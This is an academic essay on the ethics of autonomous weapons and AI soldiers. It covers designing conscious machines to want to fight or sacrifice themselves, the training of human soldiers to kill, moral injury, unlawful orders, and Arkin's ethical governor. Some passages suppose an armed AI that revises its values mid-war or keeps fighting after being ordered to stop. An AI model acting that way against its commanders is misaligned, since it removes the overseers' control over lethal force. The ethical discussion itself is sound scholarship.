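Low probabilities deserve more weight when there is evidence for them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a whole human brain. It argues that it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary person's below 1 per cent, and that even at 1 per cent the expected harm of mistreating such beings is enormous. That seems right about Emma, because her brain is organised in the same way as the brains of people we know to be conscious. We have no comparable evidence to support a figure of 1 per cent for an image classifier.

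Believing that a machine is conscious when it isn't is also harmful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning that people who make this mistake may waste resources on AI welfare and find AI harder to control for safety. In war the mistake could kill people, because armies already accept some risk to civilians to protect their own soldiers. If they counted their robots as soldiers, they might bomb a house to save a robot that feels nothing.

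A designer can do something useful without settling on how likely a system is to be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* suggests asking whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A drone that steers by comparing two images probably has none, but one that learns from a damage signal and carries some state of alarm from one mission to the next might. If the drone flies just as well without the alarm, the designer should leave it out, which may take no more than an afternoon. If it flies worse, the decision is harder, and if he keeps the alarm he should at least tell the army about it.

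## A machine designed to want to fight

A designer who can leave fear out of a machine with moral status may also be able to make it enjoy combat and accept its own destruction. The machine would then not be miserable, which answers part of Zárdai's complaint about beings made only for war. Breeders have done something similar with dogs and gamecocks, producing animals so keen to fight that they go on when badly hurt, and people who enjoy the fights say the animals love it. Few others accept this as an excuse, but that may be because the fights are bloody and serve no purpose except entertainment. The moral difference that a designed desire makes by itself is easier to judge when the purpose is good and nobody else gets hurt.

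### The probe that is glad to die

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes a space probe, built by a factory in orbit, whose first act is a three-day dive into the Sun. The probe is conscious and intelligent because it has to revise its theories and adjust its sensors on the way down, and remote control signals would take minutes to reach it. It knows its makers designed it to put the mission first and to feel intense pleasure as it sends its last findings and dissolves, and it approves.

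The two philosophers assume that the probe deserves as much moral consideration as a human being. They find its case harder to judge than that of a talking cow, adapted from a Douglas Adams novel, that urges diners to eat it. They suppose that the cow has a mind as good as the diners' but values its life less than their dinner, and they blame its creators for that. They conclude that any AI with the moral status of a human should be designed to appreciate its own value. They call this the self-respect policy.

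The probe doesn't clearly violate this policy, because it gives its life for knowledge, as a devoted human scientist might. The policy would forbid the mission if its purpose were to take the temperature of a can of soda. Schwitzgebel and Garza are troubled by the probe's history. They imagine another probe that grows up with robot parents, goes to school and chooses to become a solar scientist. It may end up identical to the original probe except for its memories, and it dives into the Sun just as happily. But it has had the chance to compare other ways of life, so they think the choice is more fully its own. They therefore propose a value-openness policy, under which an AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should get time and experience to explore them and perhaps change them. They call the ability without this opportunity "a teasing half-gift".

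They add two policies for cases of doubt. Designers should not do anything that would be heinous under a reasonable and widely held moral theory, or make AIs whose claim to human-level consideration is unclear. So an engineer who wanted a suicidal probe could give it less ability to reflect, but should then also leave out pleasure, pain and conscious thought. All four policies allow exceptions.

The weakest premise is that the probe's history matters so much. Suppose a hundred robots go through the school, and their makers gave them a temperament so well suited to solar science that ninety-nine choose the Sun. They have had years to reflect, yet the result is almost as certain as if they had never gone to school. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask only for an "appropriate" opportunity, and don't say how open the outcome has to be.

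### Willing servants

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) defends making persons who want to serve us. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", which can build a person out of flesh or metal with almost any inborn desires. His argument goes roughly like this.

1. Evolution might one day produce humans who like nothing better than helping others, and it would not be wrong to have such a child.
2. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of these humans.
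3. It makes no moral difference whether evolution or a designer supplied the desires.
4. It makes no moral difference what the person is made of.
5. So it would not be wrong to build a robot that likes nothing better than helping others.

Petersen thinks the same reasoning applies to a robot that loves doing laundry. The robot pursues its own ends while serving ours, so we don't treat it as a mere tool. It can also resist its desire, as Gandhi resisted hunger, and if it reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be wrong. Petersen admits he sometimes still feels that something about this is fishy, but he doesn't trust the feeling, because people have often felt the same about others who were merely different from them.

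His argument is weakest where it treats the origin of a desire as irrelevant. A family trapped in a valley is in the same position whether a landslide or a man trapped them, but only the man would have wronged them. Similarly, even if the duplicate is exactly as free as the human it copies, its maker may have wronged it, which evolution cannot do.

Bartek Chomanski, another philosopher, thinks the fault lies in the maker. He argues that a designer who gives a person an overwhelming desire to serve is trying to make it almost impossible for that person to choose any other life. He considers this manipulative and, following Marcia Baron, understands manipulativeness as a vice of being too ready to steer other people's choices. He thinks it is wrong even if it does the servant no harm, though he grants that the servants might be autonomous on some accounts of autonomy and that everyone might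 benefit from having them.

It is hard to say how much steering is too much. A mother who fills the house with music because she hopes her daughter will love it hardly seems vicious. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative to build a robot with even an 80 per cent chance of choosing to serve, but he concedes that any exact threshold may be arbitrary. A designer who makes sure that a robot won't be cruel also steers it, and most people would want him to. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* lists manipulativeness among the main objections to making artificial servants, but argues that this isn't a sufficient reason to criminalise the practice.

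*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that the designer also impairs the servant's autonomy. Bales makes the case as favourable to the designer as he can by imagining a servant that is happy, never has to do anything immoral, could leave whenever it liked, and has had no earlier desires overwritten. But it wants only to serve. Bales compares it to the wife in Thomas Hill's example who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Even she has some wishes of her own, while the servant wants a room vacuumed only because some human does. Bales thinks this shows a lack of self-respect, and that anyone who designs a mind to be so devoted to his own wishes fails to respect it as an agent.

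Bales assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with others and partly on how she came to have her desires. He says both assumptions are controversial. He supports the second with a story by Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing student, to make her as industrious as her classmate Ann. Ann and Beth now think alike, but Beth seems much less autonomous. Bales also holds that autonomy is central to a good life, so there are strong reasons not to impair it, though other reasons could outweigh them.

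The assumption about history seems the weakest part of this argument as well. The dean took away who Beth used to be, whereas the servant has lost nothing. Bales can answer that the disrespect matters, not the loss. But then he has to show that one can disrespect a person by creating her, which is close to what Chomanski has to show about manipulation. Bales worries that autonomy might matter only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture, though he doubts it.

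### Whether the design harms the machine

Any claim that the designers harm the machine runs into the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A machine with quite different desires would presumably have been a different machine, so if the designers hadn't made this one want to fight, it would not have existed. If it enjoys its life, then either existing is no worse for it than not existing, or the two can't be compared. If an act can wrong someone only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the designers haven't wronged the machine.

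The same reasoning gives odd results when applied to people. Petersen mentions the miller's daughter who promised her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would never have married the king, and that particular child would never have been born. If the child would prefer life with Rumpelstiltskin to no life, it's hard to say whom she harmed by promising.

One reply is that the same machine could have had other desires. Petersen considers a robot body that its makers could program either to sculpt or to do laundry. He rejects the idea that the body is the person, because it would imply that scrapping a blank body harms someone. The reply is more promising for machines that learn, because training can change a system that already exists. Bales notes this possibility but sets it aside. Suppose a hospital has a robot nurse with moral status, and an army takes it and retrains it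 to love fighting. The nurse existed before the retraining, so the army has treated it as the dean treated Beth. If the changes are so great that the fighter is a different individual, the army may have done something more like killing the nurse.

Another answer is that an act can be wrong because it brings about less good than an alternative, even if it is worse for nobody. Suppose a combat machine would have two happy years and a forestry machine would have thirty. Making the combat machine instead of the forestry machine would then be worse. But as Petersen points out about his laundry robot, this objection doesn't apply if one can make both, because the happy launderer is then made in addition to the other robot, not in its place. An army that would never pay for a forestry machine could say that its choice was between two happy years and none.

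Bales argues that you can wrong someone without making them worse off. If a husband changes his wife's order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he may wrong her even if she is no worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a more serious case, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Even if the child's life is better than no life, what the couple do is plainly wrong. Bales explains this with the philosopher Doran Smolkin's principle that people wrong someone they create if the life they give lacks a central good such as autonomy.

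This seems the best answer, though the comparison isn't perfect, because the child will presumably hate being a slave and the machine won't hate being a soldier. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong mainly because it thwarts the slave's will can condemn the couple and excuse the designers. Chomanski's objection avoids this difficulty, since the designers can be manipulative whether or not they have a victim. But if they have wronged nobody, the machine can't demand an apology or compensation from them, as it could on Bales's view.

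### When the service is killing

Petersen, Chomanski and Bales were writing about servants, so applying their arguments to war is mostly an inference. Petersen does say that, on almost any ethical view, it would be wrong to design a person with a strong desire to kill, or one who craves tasks that are dangerous for it. He doesn't argue for this, but his discussion of laundry suggests an argument. He thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, they would owe the laundry robot some unnecessarily dirty washing. By the same reasoning, people who built a machine that loved killing would owe it somebody to kill after the war, which they obviously could not provide. Peace would be bad for such a machine. Its makers could offer it simulated enemies, but if it wanted real ones, they would have to deceive it or leave it frustrated.

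The machine's consent can't settle the matter either, because it covers only what happens to the machine. A man who volunteers for a drug trial can accept risks for himself, but not for his neighbours. The people the machine attacks haven't agreed to anything, and they may also object to its enjoyment. A machine that kills because it enjoys killing is like the sniper who chose his target out of hatred, except that its designers would have given it the bad reason on purpose.

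Wanting to kill is different from being willing to kill when it is justified. A vet is willing to put down a suffering horse but is glad if it recovers, and nobody would trust their horse to a vet who was disappointed by that. Similarly, a machine that wanted to protect a harbour town would be content if the attackers turned back. If it wanted to shoot them, it would be disappointed, and might start to see attackers where there were none. A machine could also enjoy combat as a fencer enjoys a bout, without wanting anyone to die. That is less alarming, but the machine would still lose something it valued whenever an enemy surrendered.

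So Petersen could consistently defend a machine that wants to protect people and is willing to kill if it has to. He would presumably want its body tough enough that the work wasn't very dangerous for it, since he thinks good engineering could make robots safe at tasks that are dangerous for humans.

Bales complains that everything a servant machine wants is borrowed from someone else. That isn't true of a machine that loves combat for its own sake, so he would object to it less than to a machine that wants only to obey. He would still object, because its makers gave it that love to serve their own purposes. This is awkward for his argument because a commander should trust the machine that loves combat least, since it has a reason to go on fighting after being told to stop. The obedient machine will stop when told to, although it will also follow an order to bomb prisoners.

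### How much of its life should it give?

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine platoons that mix human soldiers with AI soldiers who are just as intelligent, funny and compassionate, and who talk about seeing their loved ones after the war. The only important difference is that an AI soldier will always sacrifice itself to spare a human even a small risk. For example, it will throw itself in front of a truck that has a 5 per cent chance of killing a human member of the platoon. Its programmers have made this unchangeable, but the soldier doesn't feel forced and calls its sacrifice honour and duty.

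If the AI soldier always dies when it jumps in front of the truck, and always saves the human from the risk, the platoon loses on average 20 AI soldiers for every human life it saves. Since the AI soldiers matter as much as the human ones, this is a terrible exchange, yet they are proud to make it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating them probably violates the self-respect policy. They do admire self-sacrifice when the goal is worth a life. An AI soldier that valued itself properly might still jump on a grenade that was about to kill three others, but it would not jump in front of the truck. It would also be free to hesitate over the grenade, as a human soldier would.

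It is harder to see how an army could follow the value-openness policy. A machine that can reconsider its values may decide in the middle of a war that its own side is in the wrong. That would be good if it were right, but the machine might also develop a taste for cruelty. In a note, Schwitzgebel and Garza ask whether freedom to explore values should include freedom to settle on abhorrent ones, and leave the question open. They compare it with how far parents should forbid a child to explore Nazi ideas. The stakes are higher with an armed machine, and the obvious compromise is to let it explore before anyone gives it a weapon, and to let it hand the weapon back later. The army would have to accept that some of its machines would prefer other work. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that AIs free to choose their own values would be less useful and more dangerous to humans than AIs with fixed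 ones, and say it might be wise never to create any that deserve such freedom.

### Volunteers and believers

A nurse of thirty who enlists when her country is invaded also wants to fight, in a sense, and few people think the army wrongs her by accepting. She has known another life, and although recruiters may have influenced her with posters and speeches, she could have refused and stayed at the hospital. The makers of an eager machine both ask it to fight and design it to agree. Its desire is still real, and may affect how people should treat the machine once it exists, since locking it in a warehouse might be cruel. But the machine couldn't have consented to its own creation, because it didn't exist yet.

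A machine designed to want to fight seems similar to a soldier whose elders taught him from childhood to want war. In 1943 the SS formed an armoured division largely from teenage members of the Hitler Youth. Many of them were eager to fight, and in Normandy the following summer some of them murdered Canadian prisoners. Their eagerness doesn't excuse the adults who taught them, and if anything it is part of the harm those adults did to them.

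Petersen could reply that these boys would have wanted other things if the adults had left them alone, whereas the machine had no other wishes to suppress. That difference is real, and it means the machine's makers avoid one of the wrongs done to the boys. But the boys also had families, memories and tastes that had nothing to do with the war, and those who survived could use them to start again. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth as a teenager, later emigrated to America and spent years giving talks there alongside a Jewish survivor of Auschwitz, warning audiences about what he had once believed. A machine that had never wanted anything but combat would have no other attachments or interests to help it start again.

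Designers could avoid some of this by giving the machine other things to care about. Bales thinks an AI with a wider range of desires, many of which it could drop or had developed for itself, might keep its autonomy even if its makers ensured that it served people to some extent. For a soldier machine, those desires would have to include something it could do after the war, and its makers would have to let it leave to do it.

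## Human soldiers trained to kill, and what their trainers owe them

Recruits already have families, tastes and moral beliefs when they join an army. Within a few months, their trainers add a readiness to kill on command, the kind of disposition that designers give to autonomous weapons. Much of what people believe about this training comes from S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 book *Men Against Fire*.

Marshall was a newspaperman who served as an official historian with the American army during the Second World War. He claimed that on average no more than 15 per cent of infantrymen fired at the enemy at any point in a battle, and that even in the best companies only about one man in four did. Of his several explanations, the one that lasted was that most men learn at home, at school and in church to fear aggression so deeply that they can't bring themselves to shoot. He recommended that junior leaders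 give direct orders to fire, and that riflemen practise on more realistic ranges.

After visiting Korea, Marshall reported that 55 per cent of the infantry there fired their weapons. Dave Grossman, a retired infantry officer and psychologist, put the figure for Vietnam at 90 per cent in *On Killing* (1995). On the ranges Grossman describes, a man-shaped target pops up, the soldier shoots at once, and the target drops if he hits it. Good scores earn him badges, praise and sometimes a three-day pass. Designers train some learning machines in much the same way, by rewarding them for hits.

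### A statistic nobody can trace

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Germany, thought Marshall's figures were absurd. One of his old sergeants asked, "Did the SOB think we clubbed the Germans to death?" Leinbaugh and Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, both looked for Marshall's evidence, and American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* describes what they found.

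Marshall said he had assembled whole companies after a battle and questioned the men together, taking two to four days to cover one day of fighting. But he claimed at first to have interviewed about 400 companies, then 603, then "something over 500". Spiller calculated that even 400 would have kept Marshall busy until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. John Westover, the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain none of the calculations he would have needed. Spiller concluded that Marshall had apparently invented the systematic data.

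*S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) includes an account from Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to a few group interviews in Korea in 1953. The interviews lasted an hour or two, and the question of who had fired came up only in passing. This was Marshall's second visit to Korea, and the 55 per cent figure came from the earlier one, so Brennan's account doesn't refute it. But it does make it hard to believe that Marshall routinely counted the men who fired. Chambers thinks Marshall's figure for the Second World War was probably a guess.

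Even accurate figures would not have shown what Marshall thought they did. Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall could have asked most companies about only one action, so he couldn't have known whether the same men held back every time. Soldiers also hold their fire because they can't see a target, are exhausted, or would give away their position by shooting. Canadian instructors taught men to wait until the enemy was close, and respondents to the Canadian battle questionnaires that Engen studied complained of too much shooting, never of too little. On Makin Island in the Pacific, where Marshall first tried his group interviews, a false alarm set American troops firing wildly at bushes and trees.

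Marshall still has defenders. American Heritage's *Marshall Continued* argued that his critics singled out the firing figures only because some former soldiers felt insulted, and that nobody else had observed as much combat. That may be true, but it doesn't support the figures if he never recorded who fired.

A fairly modest version of Marshall's claim survives. Some wartime reports, mostly American, complain of infantrymen who didn't shoot, and Engen allows that Marshall may have noticed a real problem in some American companies at some times. Chambers accepts that Marshall's claims contributed to changes in training meant to make soldiers fire more. But the famous rise in firing rates from 15 to 55 to 90 per cent can't show that the changes worked. Kilner says in a footnote to *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) that Grossman's figures for Korea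 and Vietnam also come from Marshall's research.

Nobody has shown that modern drills overcome an inborn resistance to killing. They may mostly teach people to shoot quickly. Ordinary reluctance may therefore protect prisoners and civilians less than some people hoped, and a machine has no reluctance unless its designers build it in.

### Killing first and thinking about it later

Pete Kilner is a retired American infantry officer who taught ethics at West Point, the US Army's academy. In an article first published in 2002, he argues that pop-up targets, fire commands and battle drills train soldiers to kill before they have decided to. Many think about the killing only afterwards, and those who can't justify what they did may suffer guilt for years. He doesn't want to abolish the drills, but he concludes that because leaders have a duty to look after their soldiers, those who teach them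 to kill must also teach them why killing can be right. In *Fighting a Just War Justly* (2005), he adds that army doctrine never addresses the morality of killing.

Kilner assumes, relying partly on Marshall, that most soldiers would choose not to kill if training didn't get in the way, though he knew that historians disputed Marshall's numbers. His conclusion doesn't really need the assumption, because a man who felt no reluctance at the time can still be horrified later. Jason Moore, an American Ranger who fought in Mogadishu in 1993, recalled shooting at people as they ran across a junction two blocks away. He said it felt like basic training and was a lot easier then than now.

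Kilner would teach soldiers a justification based on self-defence. A soldier may kill someone who has chosen to threaten life or liberty and is now carrying out the threat, if there is no other reasonable way to stop that person. Kilner thinks enemy soldiers normally meet these conditions. He argues that even conscripts chose to serve rather than accept the penalty for refusing, and that a soldier who isn't shooting is still an accomplice of those who are. He later conceded that his straightforward examples do not represent many of the enemy fighters Americans kill.

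Kilner describes a first sergeant who, during the Gulf War of 1991, heard movement inside an Iraqi bunker and shouted for the people there to come out. When nobody answered, he fired three pistol shots into it and killed two Iraqis. He seemed untroubled at the time, but years later he was in a psychiatric ward after two suicide attempts. Kilner presents him as a good soldier whose leaders never explained why his actions were justified. But it isn't obvious that they were justified, since the sergeant didn't know whether the people inside were threatening anyone or had understood him. If an instructor had taught him Kilner's conditions beforehand, they might have done more to stop him from firing than to ease his conscience afterward.

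Writers disagree about how much responsibility soldiers bear for fighting in an unjust war. An American handbook for officers from NDU Press (2017) says that the moral burden of going to war falls mainly on political leaders. The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond the Band of Brothers* summarises McMahan's view that a soldier who fights in an unjust war is responsible for doing so, even under orders. Kilner takes a middle position, that soldiers may assume their cause is just unless they have strong reason to doubt it, and should not kill if the war is immoral. A drill sergeant can teach recruits when killing is justified, but he can't promise that what they do will meet that standard, because he can't know what war they will be sent to in five years' time.

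Some officers worry that soldiers who think about morality will hesitate and die. Kilner replies that soldiers who are sure killing is right will respond faster, much as religious crusaders did. The comparison isn't reassuring, because the crusaders who took Jerusalem in 1099 massacred its inhabitants with a clear conscience. Teaching soldiers a justification for killing is valuable if it helps them recognise when they shouldn't shoot, but it makes the drills more dangerous if it only stops them worrying.

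### Whether training damages the person who has to decide

Kilner accepts the drills and wants to add to them, while the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale thinks military training itself is at fault. Wolfendale (2007) argues in *Torture and the Military Profession* that it cultivates the dispositions behind crimes of obedience, which people commit because someone in authority told them to. Podur's review of the book, *Professionals and Torturers*, lists the methods she has in mind. Trainers harden recruits to their own and other people's suffering and keep their attention on narrow technical tasks. They bind the group together, sometimes through brutal initiations. They also separate the people who give orders from those who carry them out, so that neither group feels wholly responsible.

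*Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military* (Wolfendale, 2008), a later paper on drugs and implants, describes the capacities that such methods might damage. Wolfendale says that a morally responsible agent must at least be able to reflect critically on her options and control what she does. She then distinguishes excuses from exemptions. Someone who gives peanut butter to a child without any way of knowing about his allergy has an excuse for that act, but remains a responsible person. Someone who can't understand reasons, or can't act on them, is exempt because she isn't a fit subject for blame at that moment, or perhaps ever.

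Training rarely exempts soldiers from responsibility. If all training did, every trained army would have the responsibility gap that Sparrow fears from machines, and convicting soldiers of war crimes would be as unfair as convicting children. Moore could say what he had done and regret it, which would have been impossible if his training on the range had destroyed his judgement. Drills seem to make it harder for a soldier to stop and think in the half-second in which he fires, without removing his ability to do so. He therefore shares responsibility with his trainers.

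A soldier may not have agreed to his training as freely as a drunk driver chose to drink. Wolfendale, discussing consent to drugs, argues that armies put so much pressure on their members that it is doubtful how freely anyone agrees. Before the Gulf War, for example, American regulators let the army give troops two experimental drugs without the usual informed consent. A recruit who volunteers gives some consent, but he may have little idea what the training will do to him, and he can't quit halfway through.

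Kilner and Wolfendale also differ over guilt. Kilner mostly treats it as an injury that good teaching could prevent. Wolfendale thinks soldiers are better off being able to feel guilt and remorse, because it lets them learn from what they have done and return to civilian life. She discusses propranolol, a drug that might prevent traumatic memories. People who took it before hearing an upsetting story later remembered the details but had little emotional response to them. In another experiment, the drug made people less aware of negative information while gambling. So a soldier on propranolol might sleep better but be slower to notice that something was wrong.

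Leaving out fear or remorse may spare a machine some suffering, if it can suffer, but the designer has to check what other functions those responses serve. A drone that never hesitates, for example, may also fail to respond to signs that a target is surrendering.

### What killing does to the people who do it

Post-traumatic stress disorder often starts with fear, but a soldier can also suffer because of what he did. Penn CERL (2022), the University of Pennsylvania's centre for ethics and the rule of law, describes moral injury as deep distress at moral mistreatment. The soldier may have been mistreated himself, as when he discovers that politicians sent him to fight an unjust war, or he may have watched a comrade commit an atrocity or killed an innocent person. Smith (2024), in a doctoral thesis for which he recruited ten British veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, names shame, guilt and self-loathing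 as the hallmarks of moral injury and says that they seem to resist current psychiatric treatment. Kilner's article doesn't distinguish the two conditions, because it treats guilt as showing itself as post-traumatic stress.

Larger studies support part of what he says. In 2010 the psychologist Shira Maguen and her colleagues reported on 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. Those soldiers had more post-traumatic stress symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat they had seen. In a 2012 study of Vietnam veterans, Maguen's team found that those with more experience of killing had about twice the odds of suicidal thoughts, though the estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 3.67).

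In 2018, Victoria Williamson and colleagues combined 13 studies of moral injury in various occupations. Exposure to potentially morally injurious events accounted for 9.4 per cent of the variation in post-traumatic stress symptoms, 5.2 per cent in depression and 2 per cent in suicidality. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is substantial for a single kind of experience but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

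None of these studies compares soldiers who learned to shoot by reflex with soldiers trained another way. They suggest that killing is bad for many of the people who do it, but not that reflexive training makes it worse or that Kilner's lessons would make it better. An army could test the lessons by giving them to some units before others and following both for several years. Until then, the best reason to teach soldiers why they may kill is that they are entitled to know.

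### Orders that a soldier has to refuse

Soldiers must normally obey orders, and the law lets them presume that an order is lawful unless any ordinary person would see that it is criminal. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court allows someone accused of a war crime to plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the treaty, an order to commit genocide is always manifestly unlawful.

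In October 1956 an Israeli commander told border police to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew. Villagers from Kafr Qasim who had been out working all day didn't know about it, and the police killed nearly fifty of them as they came home. Officers in some nearby villages had the same orders but let people through. The court that convicted several of the Kafr Qasim police said that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order. The officers had similar training and the same orders, so those who refused must have drawn on something their training had left intact.

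Trainers can easily wear away a soldier's readiness to refuse an unlawful order. Vietnam veterans in a 1973 study that Kilner cites rated "being told to fire" as the most important reason they fired, ahead of being fired upon. If lawful orders work this well, unlawful ones will probably work on many soldiers too. A recruit who hears only correct orders to fire during training never practises refusing one, and an hour's lecture on the law of war at the end of the course won't make up for that.

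A better course would include orders recruits should refuse and targets they should spare, and instructors would praise them for doing so. It would also teach them what to do about other people's crimes. A book on military ethics reviewed on The Cove, an Australian Army website, recommends more than a few hours of such teaching, including practice in how to intervene and report. Armies need this training because loyalty to comrades discourages soldiers from intervening or reporting. The My Lai massacre in Vietnam became public partly because Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who hadn't been there, heard about it from men he knew and wrote to Congress.

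Refusing to serve at all is different from refusing a particular order. According to *Fighting a Just War Justly*, there were more than 1,000 conscientious objectors during the Gulf War of 1991. Some had presumably enlisted in peacetime and thought seriously about killing only when they were about to do it. An army that cares about consent has to let people reconsider at that point, even though it is the most inconvenient time for the army.

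### Leaving the hard part to someone else

Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser think societies wrong soldiers even when nothing goes wrong in training. In "The Moral Exploitation of Soldiers" (2016), they argue that one person can exploit another by making them carry a moral burden, just as by underpaying them. Suppose a hospital director can't face deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, so he leaves it to a trainee who needs a good reference from him. She agrees and is paid for the shift. He has still taken unfair advantage of her, because she will have to live with a decision that was his to make.

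On this view, soldiers are in the trainee's position. Many enlist young, with few other prospects and an idealised picture of service. They then have to judge whether the war is just and whom they may kill, while the citizens who sent them think about these questions much less. The argument must still treat soldiers as responsible, since otherwise they would have no moral burden to carry.

Citizens could respond by paying closer attention to the wars they vote for, by fighting fewer of them, or by no longer asking people to do the killing. In 2010, Strawser had already defended remotely piloted drones with what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. If an army is acting justly and can do the job equally well without risking its soldiers' lives, it ought to do so. But he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle.

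Erich Riesen disagrees in the essay for the Blog of the APA that defends continued development. He points out that a drone pilot in Nevada is already safe from the enemy but still has to decide who dies. So he extends the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary physical risk to cover psychological risk and moral risk, which is the risk of becoming culpable. He argues that if autonomous weapons followed the laws of war as reliably as the average human-controlled system, they would reduce all three risks more than any feasible alternative would. Armies would therefore have strong reason to develop such weapons now and, if the technical problems can be solved, to use them.

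The machines only have to be as humane as soldiers for his argument to work, which makes it easier to defend than most arguments for autonomous weapons. But they must also lack moral status, since otherwise the army would only be moving the burden to another kind of soldier.

Riesen expects culpability to move from young soldiers to companies, governments and the bodies that set the rules. He thinks it belongs there, and that spreading it also makes it less bad. In his example, either one commander or a panel of eleven decides whether to bomb a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. If the decision is wrong, he would rather the panel had made it, because he thinks the badness of being culpable grows faster than the amount of culpability. Suppose a wrong decision carries 11 units of culpability and the badness grows with the square. The total badness is then 121 if the commander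 bears all 11 units, but only 11 if each panel member bears one.

The sum is right only if people who share a decision also divide the culpability for it. If eleven people vote to kill someone they know to be innocent, each seems about as guilty as a person who decided it alone, so the total guilt is greater. Dividing culpability makes more sense for mistakes, such as a fault that five testers each had a chance to notice. Riesen is mostly concerned with mistakes, so the objection limits his argument without defeating it. But sharing a decision may make people feel less guilty without making them less guilty. Some firing squads have given one man a blank cartridge so that each man can hope he didn't fire a fatal shot.

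He grants that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot more careless, but says it can't affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true of the weapon once it is flying, but the engineers who test it and the officer who chooses where to send it are as likely as the pilot to take less care when the blame is shared.

### Who bears the risk instead

Suppose a government sends soldiers on ten raids a year, and each raid kills two of them and six civilians, for a total of 80 deaths. It then replaces the soldiers with machines that are exactly as accurate. If it still launches ten raids, 60 civilians die as before, but no soldiers do. But raids now carry little political risk, because no soldiers die in them. If the government launches fifteen, 90 civilians die, more than the 80 soldiers and civilians who died before. Total deaths would fall only if it launched thirteen raids or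 fewer, and at thirteen, 18 more civilians would die than when it sent soldiers.

Riesen discusses the worry that making wars safer for soldiers will make wars more frequent. He replies that this worry applies equally to drones and every other technology that protects soldiers, and that its force depends on evidence. Both points are fair, and few people think armies should give up body armour to keep politicians cautious. But the evidence matters for his argument too, since a weapon that is no worse than a soldier in each raid can still do more harm over a year if it leads to more raids. The principle also applies only to just wars, and designers can't make a weapon that protects only soldiers who are in the right.

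Riesen has a better answer, which is that the machines could make enemies and civilians safer as well as the army's own soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot a farmer who keeps a rifle to protect his family. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it has been fired at, or try to destroy the rifle and leave the farmer alive. Riesen quotes an engineer, John Canning, who hoped for a "dream-machine" that would aim at weapons rather than people. This depends on commanders being willing to lose expensive machines, and budget pressure might soon make them unwilling.

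Some of the psychological burden would also move to other people. An engineer who learns that her software killed a family may suffer much as a soldier would, particularly if her employer told her it was for shooting down missiles. People who have never met a soldier may be slower to learn what the war is like, because fewer people would have fought in it and could describe it. Machines could keep better records than soldiers do, but the records would help only if someone read them.

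### Which duties reach the designer

Trainers owe recruits a justification for killing, the option to refuse, and care afterwards. Kilner's test for the justification is that soldiers should be able to see, on reflection, that they would have chosen to do what they did by reflex. A recruit can try to apply this test because he had moral beliefs before training. He can compare the official explanation with what his family taught him and decide that his sergeant is wrong. A machine whose makers supplied both its reflexes and the standard for judging them has no independent standard to use. If it has moral status, telling it that killing is justified can't replace its consent, which it never gave.

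If the machine has no moral status, nobody owes it an explanation, but the designer still owes one to the soldiers who will use it and the people it may kill. Giving the machine reasons may also be useful in practice, because stated reasons can affect what a trained model learns. Experiments would need to test whether it helps.

Of the trainers' duties, the duty to leave room for refusal applies most fully to machines, because trainers owe it mainly to the people whom soldiers might otherwise murder. Those people have the same claim against a designer, whether or not the machine can be wronged. The designer can't rely on a conscience already formed at home and school, so he has to build in the ability to refuse, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has tried to do with a weapon that holds its fire. He also has to train the machine to use that ability. If every man-shaped figure on a firing range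 is an enemy, soldiers learn there that men are enemies, and a machine learns the same from training images that include no surrendering soldiers. A right to leave the army, by contrast, makes sense only for a being that can want to do something else.

Armies should look after veterans partly for the veterans' own sake and partly because some of them bring their reflexes home, where other people have to live with them. A veteran may need treatment, work and people who will listen to him. A drone with no inner life needs none of these, but the second reason still applies to it. Time and company often weaken a veteran's reflexes, whereas a weapon's disposition doesn't fade in storage, and an army can copy it or sell it to a government with different enemies. So when a war ends, the weapon's designers should make sure that somebody retrains the software for its next use or deletes it.

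## Arkin's ethical governor, a weapon designed to hold fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has tried to design a weapon that can hold its fire. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and described the design in technical reports and in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *Communications of the ACM* reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the design.

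The main component is the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires the weapons. It can let an attack through, change it or block it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits (*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, 2012).

### How an attack gets permission

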